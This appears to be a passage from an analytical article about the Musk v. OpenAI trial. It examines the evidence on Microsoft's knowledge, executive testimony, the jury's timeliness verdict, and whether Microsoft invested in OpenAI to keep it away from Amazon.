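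Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had more than a vague suspicion. She first cited an e-mail that Scott sent on 7 March 2018, after Altman had told Microsoft of a plan for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and related services. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott wrote, adding that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". She also cited notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020, at which Nadella said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Other evidence indicated that Microsoft's executives knew of OpenAI's nonprofit mission and that Musk was a major donor, and knew by 2022 that OpenAI wanted to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

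A judge deciding this kind of motion has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, in this case Musk. Her ruling was therefore that a jury could reasonably find that Microsoft knew. She acknowledged, on the other side, that there might be no testimony that anyone had told Microsoft of a duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals would not breach an obligation to any third party.

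Gonzalez Rogers neither quotes nor describes the January 2018 thread in this reasoning. Some of her footnotes cite the parties' lists of facts only by number, so an e-mail from the thread could be the source for one of them, but those footnotes support uncontroversial points, such as Microsoft's awareness that OpenAI was a nonprofit.

The thread is weak evidence of what Microsoft knew, mainly because of its dates. It ends in January 2018, when Musk was still on OpenAI's board and Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI would do its best to remain a nonprofit. Altman did not pitch the commercial venture to Microsoft until March. The help under discussion in January was cheap computing for a nonprofit laboratory, and Musk himself had asked Nadella for more of it the previous June.

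The part of the thread most useful to Musk is probably the discussion of what Microsoft would get in return. Altman had offered to share OpenAI's technology and intellectual property, and Nadella wanted to know how OpenAI's research could help Microsoft "get ahead". A lawyer could argue that Microsoft was bargaining for the results of a charity's work. But a laboratory can share its research with a sponsor and still publish it, and nothing in Tanzer's summary of the offer suggests that OpenAI would have stopped publishing.

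### The testimony

Musk's lawyers introduced the thread at trial to show how Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI had changed. Jurors saw it on 7 May, four days before Nadella testified. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, he described the early discounts as a loss-leader, a sale made at a loss in the hope of some other benefit, in this case marketing. That fits what his executives wrote, although by 2018 they thought the benefit had been small. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyers went through the later deals to show Microsoft gaining more and more access to OpenAI's technology and control over it. The thread was a useful starting point because in January 2018 Microsoft was a supplier with no claim on OpenAI's research. After three investments, it had an exclusive licence and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI.

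Scott testified on 13 May and explained the March 2018 e-mail publicly for the first time. According to GeekWire, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising bigger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI, OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sits on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board.

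The thread makes Scott's scepticism about OpenAI's next proposal easier to believe, because he had argued two months before the March e-mail that Microsoft was getting too little from OpenAI. If his testimony has the order of events right, OpenAI had left for Google by 7 March, within eight weeks of the January debate.

Other parts of Scott's explanation are less convincing. He had written about "donors" in the plural, and Hoffman's investment showed only that one of them approved. Scott also testified that when he wrote the e-mail he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. One of Musk's lawyers then showed him an earlier message in which Horvitz wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet", and Scott confirmed that he had received it. Scott's own wording is just as awkward for him, because he had contrasted an "open effort"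 with a "closed" business. He may have meant "open" more loosely than open source, but he evidently thought the donors had paid partly for openness.

Horvitz's message may come from the thread, since he wrote to Scott and the others about OpenAI in January 2018. GeekWire does not date it or say which exchange it belongs to, and the line does not appear in the parts of Horvitz's January reply that GeekWire printed earlier. If it belongs there, it is the most direct evidence in the thread of what Microsoft knew. But knowing that OpenAI had a principle of openness is not the same as knowing that it owed its donors a legal duty to keep to it.

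Microsoft's defence was that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances. Michael Wetter, who leads its corporate development, testified that its usual checks had turned up "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Scott, asked whether Microsoft had checked specifically for compliance with nonprofit law, said he did not know. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told jurors in his closing argument that the March e-mail showed only that the company "took time to get answers to those questions" before it went ahead. The investment came sixteen months after the e-mail, but the answer about donors that Scott described in court had come over dinner with Altman, who was raising $500 million at the time.

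### The verdict and the appeal

Cohen mainly argued that Musk had waited too long to sue if he already believed what he tweeted in September 2020. Musk wrote the tweet after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, saying that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The American Bazaar gives the cut-off for the third count, the claim against Microsoft, as 14 November 2021, almost fourteen months after the tweet.

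The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May after less than two hours of deliberation, GeekWire reported. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a duty, whether Microsoft knew of it, or whether Microsoft's money counted as substantial help. GeekWire's phrase for the outcome, "not liable on all claims", is correct, but it does not mean that the jurors believed Scott. Microsoft's statement, which Fortune printed, was more exact and welcomed the dismissal of the claims "as untimely". The January ruling remains the court's assessment of the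 evidence on what Microsoft knew, and in it the court concluded only that a jury could have found against the company.

According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the jury also avoided deciding whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion into a business. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that Musk could, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

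Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but its article and the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* report only that he had announced an appeal. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, Shubha Ghosh, a law professor there, thought such appeals very rare because the time limit is "usually a clear rule". The verdict did not cover a second group of claims in the lawsuit, mostly under antitrust law, which Gonzalez Rogers had put into a later phase.

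### Whether Microsoft invested to keep OpenAI from Amazon

Journalists were more interested in why Microsoft later changed its mind. The web address of the Sherwood News story from May 2026 contains the words "invested to keep them from Amazon", probably left over from an earlier headline. The headline now says only that Microsoft "wanted to keep it from Amazon", which is a reasonable summary of what Zander wrote in January 2018. The wording in the address connects his fear to a decision Microsoft made eighteen months later, and there is little evidence for that connection.

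In early 2018, Microsoft declined to give OpenAI the $35 million to $50 million in credits it wanted, despite the fear that OpenAI would move to Amazon. That fear could explain Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 only if something had made it much stronger in between. But by then OpenAI had left Azure for Google, not Amazon.

Microsoft's executives explained the investment in 2019 by pointing to Google. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an e-mail exchange written a month before Microsoft announced the investment, and it became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Scott told Nadella and Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. His example was BERT, a language model that Google had developed. Microsoft had the design but still needed about six months to train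 a large version, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft had a copy, Google had had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones.

Scott wrote that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the message to Hood the same day and told her it explained why he wanted to make the investment.

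That June, Scott and Hood made a similar case to Microsoft's board in a confidential memo, which GeekWire described after Scott's testimony. They wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had achieved, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands were large enough to show what Microsoft needed to build, an advantage Google already had.

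In January 2018 Nadella had complained that Microsoft was renting hardware to OpenAI with "no real learning/feedback cycle". The memo gave such a cycle as a main reason to invest. OpenAI's demand for GPUs had looked like a cost in 2018, but after Scott saw Microsoft struggle to train BERT, he valued the practice Azure would get from meeting that demand. Within six months of the deal the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

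This evidence is biased by how it became public. Redactions cover much of Scott's e-mail, and it was released in a case about Google, which probably explains why the visible parts concern Google. Press coverage of the e-mail in 2024 also focused on Google. Engadget's headline was *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*, and *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) emphasised how "spooked" Microsoft was by its AI rivals. When e-mails mentioning Amazon came out two years later, the coverage shifted to Amazon.

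The board memo is stronger evidence, because it became public in Musk's case and contains the same argument about Google. GeekWire's account of the memo mentions no argument about Amazon. Scott and Hood were trying to win approval and may have exaggerated how far behind Microsoft was. Gates, for one, needed persuading, because he wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", according to Nadella's deposition. But if Scott and Hood had thought the threat of losing OpenAI to Amazon, the market leader in cloud computing, was decisive, that would have been a persuasive argument too.

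The view that Microsoft invested to keep OpenAI away from Amazon describes the deal more accurately than it explains Microsoft's motive. Under the 2019 agreement Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary, which shut out Amazon as well as Google. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Microsoft also got the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Hood told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure revenue and not from the investment itself. Without exclusivity, some of that revenue would have gone to other cloud companies. Microsoft clearly wanted to keep OpenAI away from its rivals, but it had also wanted that in 2018, when it declined to keep subsidising OpenAI.

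### Whether the fear came true

OpenAI eventually returned to Amazon. In November 2025 the two companies announced a seven-year contract for OpenAI to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. In February 2026 they announced an expansion worth another $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their partnership on 27 April 2026, the opening day of the trial. OpenAI can now offer its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Amazon moved the next day to bring OpenAI's models to its platform.

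Part of Zander's "worst case scenario" therefore came true. He had feared a big innovation that OpenAI "shared with our competition", and Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor, can now sell OpenAI's models. But he had imagined OpenAI would "ditch Azure" before Microsoft had any share in the discovery. By 2026 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it stood to gain even from the models that Amazon sold. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had also committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, more than the $138 billion it had announced for AWS.

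In return for agreeing to the new terms, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue up to a total of $38 billion, according to GeekWire, citing The Information. The new terms also dropped a provision under which Microsoft might have lost access to later models once OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI. That loss would have been closer to what Zander feared, because it could have come just when OpenAI's technology became most valuable.

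Microsoft paid far more for this position than OpenAI had asked for in 2018. Wetter put its total spending related to OpenAI, including investment commitments, infrastructure and hosting, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. In 2018 Nadella's executives had complained that OpenAI could replace Azure with any other supplier. Nadella later came to worry about Microsoft's own dependence on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had helped to make Microsoft's fortune by choosing Microsoft's software for the first IBM personal computer, and Microsoft later overtook IBM. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".
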